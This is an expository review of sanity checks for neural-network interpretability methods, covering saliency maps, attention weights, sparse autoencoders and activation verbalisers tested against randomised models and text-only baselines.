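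Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, has the same property. In a linear model it gives each pixel $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the baseline, so every pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that on a random linear model the result is a noisy copy of the input.

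The scores are correct, since a black pixel contributes nothing to this sum. The mistake is to treat the outline as something the model learned. A plain gradient map avoids this mistake because it shows only $w$, which for a random linear model is noise with no outline.

### Backpropagation that rebuilds the image

In convolutional networks, the problem is worst for two methods that alter the gradient to get a sharper picture. Many of these networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Let $y$ be the value entering a ReLU and $R$ the gradient arriving from the layer above. The plain gradient, the deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus, and guided backpropagation pass back, respectively,

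$$\mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R, \qquad \mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R, \qquad \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only the plain gradient is a true derivative. The other two methods discard negative gradients, and their maps show crisp edges and recognisable objects.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested whether saliency maps characterise the unit they are supposed to explain. They ran an image through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and kept everything the backward pass needs from that run, such as which ReLUs were active. They then made maps for the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all units. In the deeper layers, the maps barely differed. They picked out the main object in the image well enough to help separate it from the background, but choosing a different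 class did not make them pick out a different object.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reported this for the plain gradient too. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, disagreed about that. They measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes over 10,000 images and found that it was much larger for the plain gradient than for the two altered versions. The findings may be compatible, because two noisy maps can look alike and still differ in most pixels.

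Nie and colleagues also explained why guided backpropagation copies the image. Consider a small patch $y$ of the image and a filter $w$ whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The filter's ReLU is active only if $w^\top y > 0$. If inactive filters count as zero, the average over many filters is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}(w^\top y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

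Random filters that respond to an image patch resemble that patch on average. Guided backpropagation sums these filters, weighted by the gradients from the layers above. It discards negative gradients, so the filters reinforce each other and their sum approaches the patch. Doing this for every patch approximately recovers the image. The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, which are as common as the positive ones, so the filters cancel and leave noise.

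The explanation depends on each filter covering only a small patch. A 3×3 colour filter has 27 entries, and about a thousand such filters are enough for a close average. In a fully connected network, each unit covers the whole image, so the network needs far more units. Even with 70,000 hidden units, it gave a poorer picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Training changes the maps, but mostly by removing patches that the convolutional layers have learned to filter out, such as those without edges. When Nie and colleagues used trained weights in the convolutional layers of the VGG-16 network but left its final classifying layers random, guided backpropagation produced almost the same map as for the fully trained network. When they slightly altered a picture of a panda so that the network misclassified it, the plain gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation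 map stayed almost the same.

### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues turned such observations into two general tests. In the weight test, a researcher makes a map for the trained model, replaces the model's weights with random ones, makes the map again and compares the two. They mainly randomised the layers cumulatively from the output layer downwards, so that each step destroyed more of what the network had learned. This took 17 steps for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while keeping the others trained, and ran tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

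In the label test, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a second network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorising, and their accuracy on new images stayed at chance. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on true labels, the map can't explain any relation between images and labels.

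| Method | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs are scrambled | Outline stays, signs change |

GradCAM weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, which gives a coarse map. Adebayo and colleagues count the gradient and GradCAM as passing their tests, and guided backpropagation as failing. Guided backpropagation combined with GradCAM also failed.

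"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares guided backpropagation maps from a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones and from a copy of that network with random weights. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable. A doctor could find the highlighted bones plausible, even though the map would look almost the same if the network had learned nothing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The results looked strikingly similar, and the methods that most resembled the edge detector were the ones that failed. Part of the resemblance can be explained using a small network that slides one filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then a sum of filter entries, and the entries included depend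 on which neighbouring ReLUs are active. In a uniform region the same ones are active everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient, whether or not the filter has been trained.

People who judge a saliency map by eye are therefore likely to be misled. Edges often lie on the object that determines the class, so a map that highlights edges will seem to confirm a reader's expectation that the model relies on the object.

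### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients pass if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues' own figures support this, since the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The disagreement is about whether people use the signed scores or only their sizes. A reader who sees only the sizes, as in the five-pixel example, has lost the information that distinguishes the trained model from the random one.

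Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check that compares its maps for a trained and a random network. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights it. The map for a random network may highlight it too, so the two maps can match even if the method depends on the model. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

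They designed tasks where the right map should depend on what the network had learned. In one, each picture combined a photograph from a first group of classes, such as espresso, with one from a second group, such as baboons, and the label depended only on the first. After training, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon. With random weights, or with weights pretrained on other images, they highlighted both photographs. In another task, one network had to name a digit and a second network had to name a shape drawn beside it. Both methods highlighted the object that each network had to name.

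These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on training, but they don't show that it explains a particular classification. Under Nie and colleagues' account, maps can lose whatever the convolutional layers filter out, and a network trained to ignore baboons may well filter them out early. Yona and Greenfeld also show example maps rather than measuring the differences over a whole dataset. They accept that a method should depend on the model it explains, but conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

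Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined a conflict between two ways of evaluating saliency maps. They blurred the regions of an image with the highest saliency scores and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient by this measure, although it does worse on the weight test. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards in proportion to each unit's contribution, also did better than the gradient. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring, like all ablations, gives the network unfamiliar inputs, but they traced much of the conflict to the weight test itself.

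Part of the trouble is that noise scores well. A common measure of similarity between two maps is SSIM, which compares them patch by patch. It multiplies a factor for how close the two patches' averages are by a factor for how much their values vary together:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are matching patches from the two maps, and $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, so this factor and the whole product are too. A method that output new random numbers every time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the model. When Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures, they found an average SSIM of 0.00023 between two random maps and 0.00027 between a gradient map and a random map. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps gradient maps pass the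 test.

Random weights also leave more of the network's behaviour intact than one might expect. Suppose two regions of an image produce activations of 5 and 1, and the next layer multiplies each by an independent random weight. The weaker region contributes more only if its weight is more than five times the size of the other weight, which happens in about 13% of draws. So a region with strong activations usually keeps its influence after the layers above it are randomised, and a faithful map should still highlight it.

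Skip connections preserve even more because they add a layer's input to its output, so part of the network's score does not depend on the randomised weights. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer in ResNet-34, which has skip connections, and the scores for its 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The explanation also stayed almost the same, as it should when the scores are so similar. A transformer's residual stream is a chain of skip connections, so randomising a single block is a weak test for the same reason.

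Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check. If randomising the weights doesn't change a method's map, the method is suspect, but among methods that pass, a larger change doesn't mean a better method. They suggest excluding from the comparison any input features the model doesn't respond to and any part of the explanation that passes through skip connections, though they concede that this requires adjustments for each architecture.

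Hedström and colleagues later proposed two revised tests. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random, rather than comparing maps. The reasoning is that a map of a random function should have less structure than a map of a trained one.

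In recent studies that use the original test, the results still depend on how similarity is measured. *Playing the network backward* omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and reports rank correlation and HOG, which compares local edge directions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a method whose result depends on this choice. After the network's last three layers were given random weights, the method's new maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 with the original maps, so the method seemed to fail. SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56, which would count as a clear change.

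The order of randomisation also matters. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) compared three versions of the test on one method. At the fourth layer, the correlation with the original map was 0.02 when layers were randomised from the top down, −0.18 from the bottom up, and 0.92 when only that layer was randomised. The 0.92 correlation may mean that the method misses the effect of the change, or only that the network doesn't need that layer's trained weights.

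### Attention weights as explanations

In language processing, many researchers had been taking explanations directly from a network's attention weights. A recurrent classifier with attention produces a hidden state $h_j$ for each word, gives each word a weight $a_j$, and bases its answer on the sum $\sum_j a_j h_j$. The weights add up to one, so they appear to show how much each word mattered.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed the claim that attention weights explain a model's output. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving each word out, and found generally weak correlations for recurrent networks. They also shuffled the weights, and in a separate test searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same output, which they often found. They argued that the original weights can't be the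 reason for an output if quite different weights lead to the same one.

If two words have the same hidden state $h$, then $0.9h + 0.1h$ equals $0.1h + 0.9h$, so moving attention weight from one word to the other has no effect. Hidden states in a recurrent network are seldom identical, but each contains information about neighbouring words. The weight on $h_j$ is therefore not a weight on word $j$ alone, and moving attention from one word to the next may change little.

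In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Zeroing the highest weight often left the decision unchanged. They usually had to zero more weights to change the decision when they started with the highest weights than when they used an order that took gradients into account. They concluded that attention is a noisy and unreliable indicator of importance.

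Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*, also in 2019. Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, while a real model's weights come from parameters trained together with everything else. Finding alternative weights for one text doesn't show that another model would use them. They therefore trained whole adversarial models to imitate the original's answers with different attention. They also fed the attention weights from the original and adversarial models to a simpler classifier that looks at each word without its context. The classifier did better with the original weights, so those weights carried information about the task.

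One control, similar to the untrained-network baseline for probes, fixed all attention weights at the same value. This hardly lowered accuracy on some datasets. On those datasets, the network doesn't need attention to do the task, so its attention weights are a poor place to look for an explanation.

Both sides can be right because they answered different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights are often not necessary for a model's answer, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can still reflect something the model learned. All these experiments used recurrent networks or simpler models, although transformers were already in wide use. The results cannot settle either question for transformers, which have many attention heads in many layers instead of one set of weights just before the output.

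Transformers give a separate reason for caution, because a head multiplies each attention weight by a vector $W h_j$ before adding the result to the residual stream. Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.9 and a vector $W h_j$ of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the second token contributes more than five times as much with a ninth of the attention. In later layers, each position also contains information from many others. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace this mixing, but it still leaves out the vectors $W h_j$.

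### Randomisation tests on transformers

Zafar and colleagues tested both concerns on text transformers in 2021. They compared explanations between classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and between trained classifiers and classifiers with random weights. Both comparisons gave results that faithful explanations should not give. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites their work as part of the evidence that a different random start can radically change an explanation. Their work was a deliberate extension of known concerns to a newer architecture, where the old warning about attribution still held.

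Multiplying the gradient by the embedding doesn't erase part of a text input as it erases the black pixels in the five-pixel example, because no word has an embedding of zero. But if some words have much longer embedding vectors than others, the product will tend to rank them higher whatever the gradient is. Also in 2021, Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the tests on image and text classifiers, and Binder and colleagues cite them for the finding that one method can perform very differently when the model and task change.

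The same difficulty with measuring similarity arises in more recent tests on vision transformers. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the weight test to a transformer that classifies medical images and produces its own map of important patches. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the new map and the original was 0.963, which suggests that the map hardly depends on the weights. But the rank correlation was negative, and the two maps shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, close to the 10% expected by chance.

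Cosine similarity is misleading for saliency maps whose values are all positive and close together. The maps $(10, 11, 12)$ and $(12, 11, 10)$ rank three patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. In one study, a gradient-based version of attention rollout had a similarity close to 1 after randomisation, although its rankings deteriorated. The method had also done well in input-perturbation tests, a result the researchers treat with caution. Integrated gradients changed most, with a similarity of 0.628.

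*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised another vision transformer, HiT, from the output layer downwards. Randomising the final classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the ordinary correlation, and both then levelled off. Most of the measured change therefore came from that one layer, and randomising the remaining layers added little, as would be expected if the measure reaches its minimum early. This is another reason not to treat the size of the change as a grade.

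*GeoXplain* (2026) tested several methods on Aurora, a large weather model built around a transformer. The maps weakened as the researchers randomised more of the network, and every map was almost empty once they reached the input layers. All the methods passed, but the test was easy because if a random network's output barely responds to its input, an empty map is correct and almost any method will produce one. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reported an extreme case in a convolutional network. With fully random weights, the output no longer depended on the image regions that two of the methods switch on and off. Those methods gave constant maps, and the study set their similarity to zero by convention.

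### What a pass establishes

A map that passes the weight test depends on the model's parameters, and one that passes the label test depends on what the training data taught the model. Passing these tests rules out a method that behaves like an edge detector, but it doesn't establish that the highlighted pixels are the ones the model used. In a linear model with weights 4 and 1, a method that scored each pixel by $1/|w_i|$ would give 0.25 and 1. Its map would change with the weights, so it would pass both tests while ranking the pixels in the wrong order.

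Researchers who use the tests increasingly acknowledge their limits in print. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such results, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for its purpose. *GeoXplain* likewise warns that passing doesn't establish scientific validity. *GeoXplain* also checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output between a reference input and the real one. That check has a gap too, which Bilodeau and colleagues examined in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

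### The impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods with two attractive properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline (or its average output). It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. They proved that for a class of models as flexible as neural networks, any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing when used to predict how the model behaves near the input.

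Two models with a single feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both models, $f$ and $g$, give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the whole difference, so the score is 1 for both. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88. The score is correct by its definition and depends on the model, but it doesn't show whether a higher feature value would increase the output.

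*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the theorem as showing that no attribution method satisfies intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. The theorem is narrower than that. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$ at the input. As a worst-case result, it also shows only that models with the same scores and opposite behaviour exist within the class, and doesn't estimate how often people would train such models.

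The gradient is also misleading in this example. Its value of −1 for $g$ suggests that lowering the feature would increase the output. A small decrease does, but lowering the feature all the way to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. The complete method gives this change correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know about the model, then testing that directly by running the model on suitable inputs. Evaluating $g$ at 0 and at 1.1 answers both questions without a map. An input with thousands of pixels or tokens has far too many possible changes to try them all, and many of the altered inputs will be unlike anything in the training data. A saliency map can still help choose which changes to try.

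## Do sparse autoencoders and written explanations of activations repeat these errors?

Some newer interpretability tools were developed alongside the transformer. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that a person or a language model can label, and other systems turn activations directly into English. Their output is easy to read, but it may not reflect what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation maps were also easy to read, and they hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. Researchers can test the newer tools in the same way, by randomizing the network or part of the tool and checking whether the results get worse.

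### Patterns in random directions

A common way to find out what a unit does is to run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that activate the unit most, and look for something they share. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations at one layer, the top image for unit $i$ is the one that maximises $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $e_i$ has a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$, which mixes all the units:

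$$x' = \arg\max_{x} \; \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

On handwritten digits, the images that most activated a single unit shared some feature, such as a round lower stroke. The images that most activated a random direction did too, and the same was true for photographs in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, and that studying single units reveals no more than studying random mixtures of them. They judged this by eye from a few rows of images, without counting. They also cautioned that such images don't explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

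*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested the claim quantitatively. It applied random rotations to AlexNet's activations, so that every axis became a mixture of units, and counted how many axes still detected a recognisable concept. Rotation reduced that number significantly, so single units in these networks were more interpretable than random directions. Both findings can hold, because a direction may produce ten similar images without reliably detecting what they have in common.

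Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a transformer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and recorded the last layer's summary vector for each sentence. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top-activating or random sentences.

| Ten sentences chosen as | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern (%) | Only one did (%) |
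|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 | 38 |

Random directions did as well as neurons. The patterns also changed with the dataset. Neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset, to historical events with dates in another, and, in novels, to people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

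For example, suppose one dataset contains only questions about songs, where a neuron's value is 5, and questions about mathematics, where it is 1. A second dataset contains sentences that begin with a date, where the value is 4, and sentences about geography, where it is 0. The neuron would look like a song neuron in the first dataset and a date neuron in the second. BERT places similar sentences close together, so most of a direction's top examples in a dataset will come from whichever group lies furthest along it. The annotators saw real groups of sentences but learned little about the direction from them.

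Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning. Within a single dataset, for 23 to 30% of pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose. This held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce. They concluded that such directions are hard to identify from top examples, and recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

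They cite Szegedy and colleagues only for the finding that some neurons respond to related images, and don't mention the result about random directions, so that part of their study looks like a rediscovery. Some later work did take their own warning into account. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) discusses the illusion and reports how many different datasets supplied each neuron's top examples, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

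### How a sparse autoencoder is trained and scored

One explanation for neurons with several meanings is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions from an activation vector $x$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

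The encoder computes a long list $z$ of feature values, where $f$ sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder adds up the matching directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values.

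This objective does not measure whether a person could understand the features or whether the network uses them, so researchers score the features afterwards. One score is explained variance, the share of the variation in $x$ that the reconstruction captures. Another is an interpretability score. A language model reads the text passages that activate a feature most and writes a short description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature, and the score measures how well it predicts. The new passages include some that activate the feature weakly, which guards against descriptions that fit only the strongest activations. But the new passages usually come from the same dataset as the original ones, so a description that fits only that dataset can still score well.

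### Features from random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. One copy had each weight matrix replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

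They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and tested the descriptions. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Randomised versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

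For example, these autoencoders found a feature in layer 20 of a fully randomised model whose top examples mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The feature is active on the token "Stark" in all three. The Llama model described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

Multiplying by random weights can preserve whatever sparse structure the data already have. Suppose that $x = Dz + \epsilon$, where only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero, the columns of $D$ are feature directions, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A random matrix $W$ gives

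$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\epsilon$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$, but the same entries of $z$ are active on the same inputs. An autoencoder trained on $Wx$ can therefore find features that follow $z$, even though $W$ is untrained. In text, the simplest sparse $z$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and only one entry is active at each position. A random embedding matrix still gives each token a fixed vector, and the residual stream carries that vector to later layers because each block only adds to it. A feature for one token is easy to describe, and its activations are easy to predict.

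The control supports this account, because scores fell to near chance when tokens had no fixed vector. The range of tokens that activate each feature also supports it, since this range widened in later layers of trained models but stayed narrow in randomised ones. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser. When they fed a random two-layer network either sparse data or Gaussian noise, autoencoders compressed the two sets of outputs almost equally well. Heap and colleagues leave open which mechanism matters more in transformers.

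Heap and colleagues present their study as the same kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues ran on saliency maps, so they were knowingly extending that work, though they don't cite the earlier results on random directions. Bricken and colleagues had already used a randomised control on a small model, where the scores passed. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not establish that autoencoders capture what a trained transformer has learned, though they do not claim that autoencoders fail to do so. They call for researchers to use randomised baselines routinely.

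### Autoencoders with random parts

A good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the directions that generated the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

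They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding one part at or near its random starting values. In the "frozen decoder", the feature directions stayed random. In the "frozen encoder", the weights that determine when each feature is active stayed random, apart from a threshold. The "soft-frozen" decoder could change, but each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives averages over three runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

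| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature most related to a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, and that the usual scores can't be used to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

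"Match" overstates much of this result, because the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the versions are equal.

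The editing score also has a high floor. The test copies feature values from one subject to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is not far above that. At layer 19, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test can barely distinguish them there.

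The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained one on editing, but it is less random than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

satisfies the constraint and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is almost at right angles to $r$, so each feature can lean a long way towards something learned. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible lean to 0.31. Under that limit, editing fell to 0.681 and probing to 0.637, so much of the performance survives with directions that are close to random. The encoder was free to learn throughout.

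### What defenders of the features can say

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how people evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method. These papers also contain evidence in favour of the features. Heap and colleagues found that trained models, unlike randomised ones, produced some features that respond to many different words and still fit their descriptions. They also report that Karvonen and colleagues, working on chess games in 2024, extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

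Another defence is that features carry meaning in small groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the classifier five features. The best baseline was then 3 to 8% behind the trained autoencoder, a gap they consider too small to support the defence. But in three of the four comparisons on Gemma, the trained autoencoder's lead was larger with five features than with one, so the defence has more support than they acknowledge.

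The usefulness of sparse autoencoders is harder to defend, because simple methods already work for some of the same tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoder features generalise poorly across tasks, including a 2025 case study by Kantamneni and colleagues of probes built on these features. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that simple baselines beat autoencoders at steering a model's behaviour. Another source they cite is a Google DeepMind team that reported negative results in March 2025 and gave the method a lower priority. A researcher who already has labelled examples of a concept can train an ordinary probe. Autoencoders have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which concepts to look for, which comparisons of probes on labelled datasets don't measure.

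### Whose knowledge is in a written description?

A more direct approach is to have a language model (the verbaliser) describe in words an activation from the model under study (the target). In Patchscopes, the researcher copies one of the target's activations into the verbaliser as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

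A correct answer can come from information stored in the target model, from the input text, or from information already stored in the verbaliser. Only the first would be what Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call privileged information, which is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They designed a series of controls to distinguish the three sources.

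The simplest control gives the verbaliser the original text and the question but not the activations. On six kinds of fact from earlier studies, such as a country's currency, this text-only baseline averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B as both the verbaliser and the model being explained. LIT had the same average, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both methods. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbaliser has used any information beyond the input.

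They next tested whether the verbaliser could be recovering the input text from the activations. A separate model, trained on 8.8 million passages, reconstructed the input from one layer's activations, and an ordinary Llama answered from the reconstruction. This method averaged 64%, against 61% for LIT on the same layer. The paper states that reconstruction always did better, but LIT scored higher in its figures on two of the six kinds of fact, both about athletes. The result still shows that the activations contain enough of the input to account for most of LIT's success.

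They trained targets on biographies of made-up people to separate what the target had learned from what the verbaliser had learned. In one version, each person's attributes fit what the name suggests. In a second, they shuffled the attributes among people, and in a third, they used invented words for both names and attributes. The table gives the average accuracy over six attributes, including country and favourite food.

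| Attributes | Text only (%) | LIT (%) | Patchscopes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 15.2 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| Shuffled | 1.2 | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| Invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verbalisers were most accurate when they could guess the attributes from the name. Given activations from a target that had learned the shuffled attributes, they named the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the learned ones. Patchscopes keeps some accuracy in the second row partly because it produces one answer per layer and is scored as correct if any of them is right, which raises its accuracy on favourite sports and games.

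The zeros in the last row should be interpreted with caution, because a verbaliser that was not trained on an invented word may be unable to write it even if it decodes the activation correctly. Li and colleagues therefore trained the verbaliser on the invented facts too, and used at most ten values per attribute. LIT then averaged 24%. A linear probe did about as well, so the attributes may be hard to read from these activations by any method.

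A more damaging result came from the reverse arrangement, in which the verbaliser knew the invented facts and the target had never seen them. LIT averaged 27%. Whether the target knew the facts made little difference to the score, so the verbaliser's answers must have come largely from its own knowledge. Control tasks address a similar worry about probes, but a verbaliser can draw on everything a language model has learned, not just on training labels as a probe does.

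### Later systems

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider range of questions and tested them on secrets. They fine-tuned a target model to play Taboo, giving hints about a word such as "tree" without ever saying it. Their oracle revealed both the target's goal and the word. This is a better test than questions about currencies, because the secret comes from the target's fine-tuning and never appears in the text. But good hints narrow down the word, so a fair baseline would let a model guess the word from the transcript.

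*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem the text-inversion confound, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. Part of the standard training rewards this by training the oracle to predict the tokens before and after a stretch of activations. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes changes that include a better set of conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and training on text that the target model wrote.

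Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, add a check that earlier verbalisers lacked. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a description $d$, and a second model $R$ tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

$$d = V(h), \qquad \hat{h} = R(d), \qquad \text{reward} = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

English text replaces the sparse code $z$. A vague description usually gives a poor reconstruction, so training favours detail. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models are first trained on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text. The verbaliser therefore starts out summarising the input, and Li and colleagues found that this kind of description was uninformative about the target.

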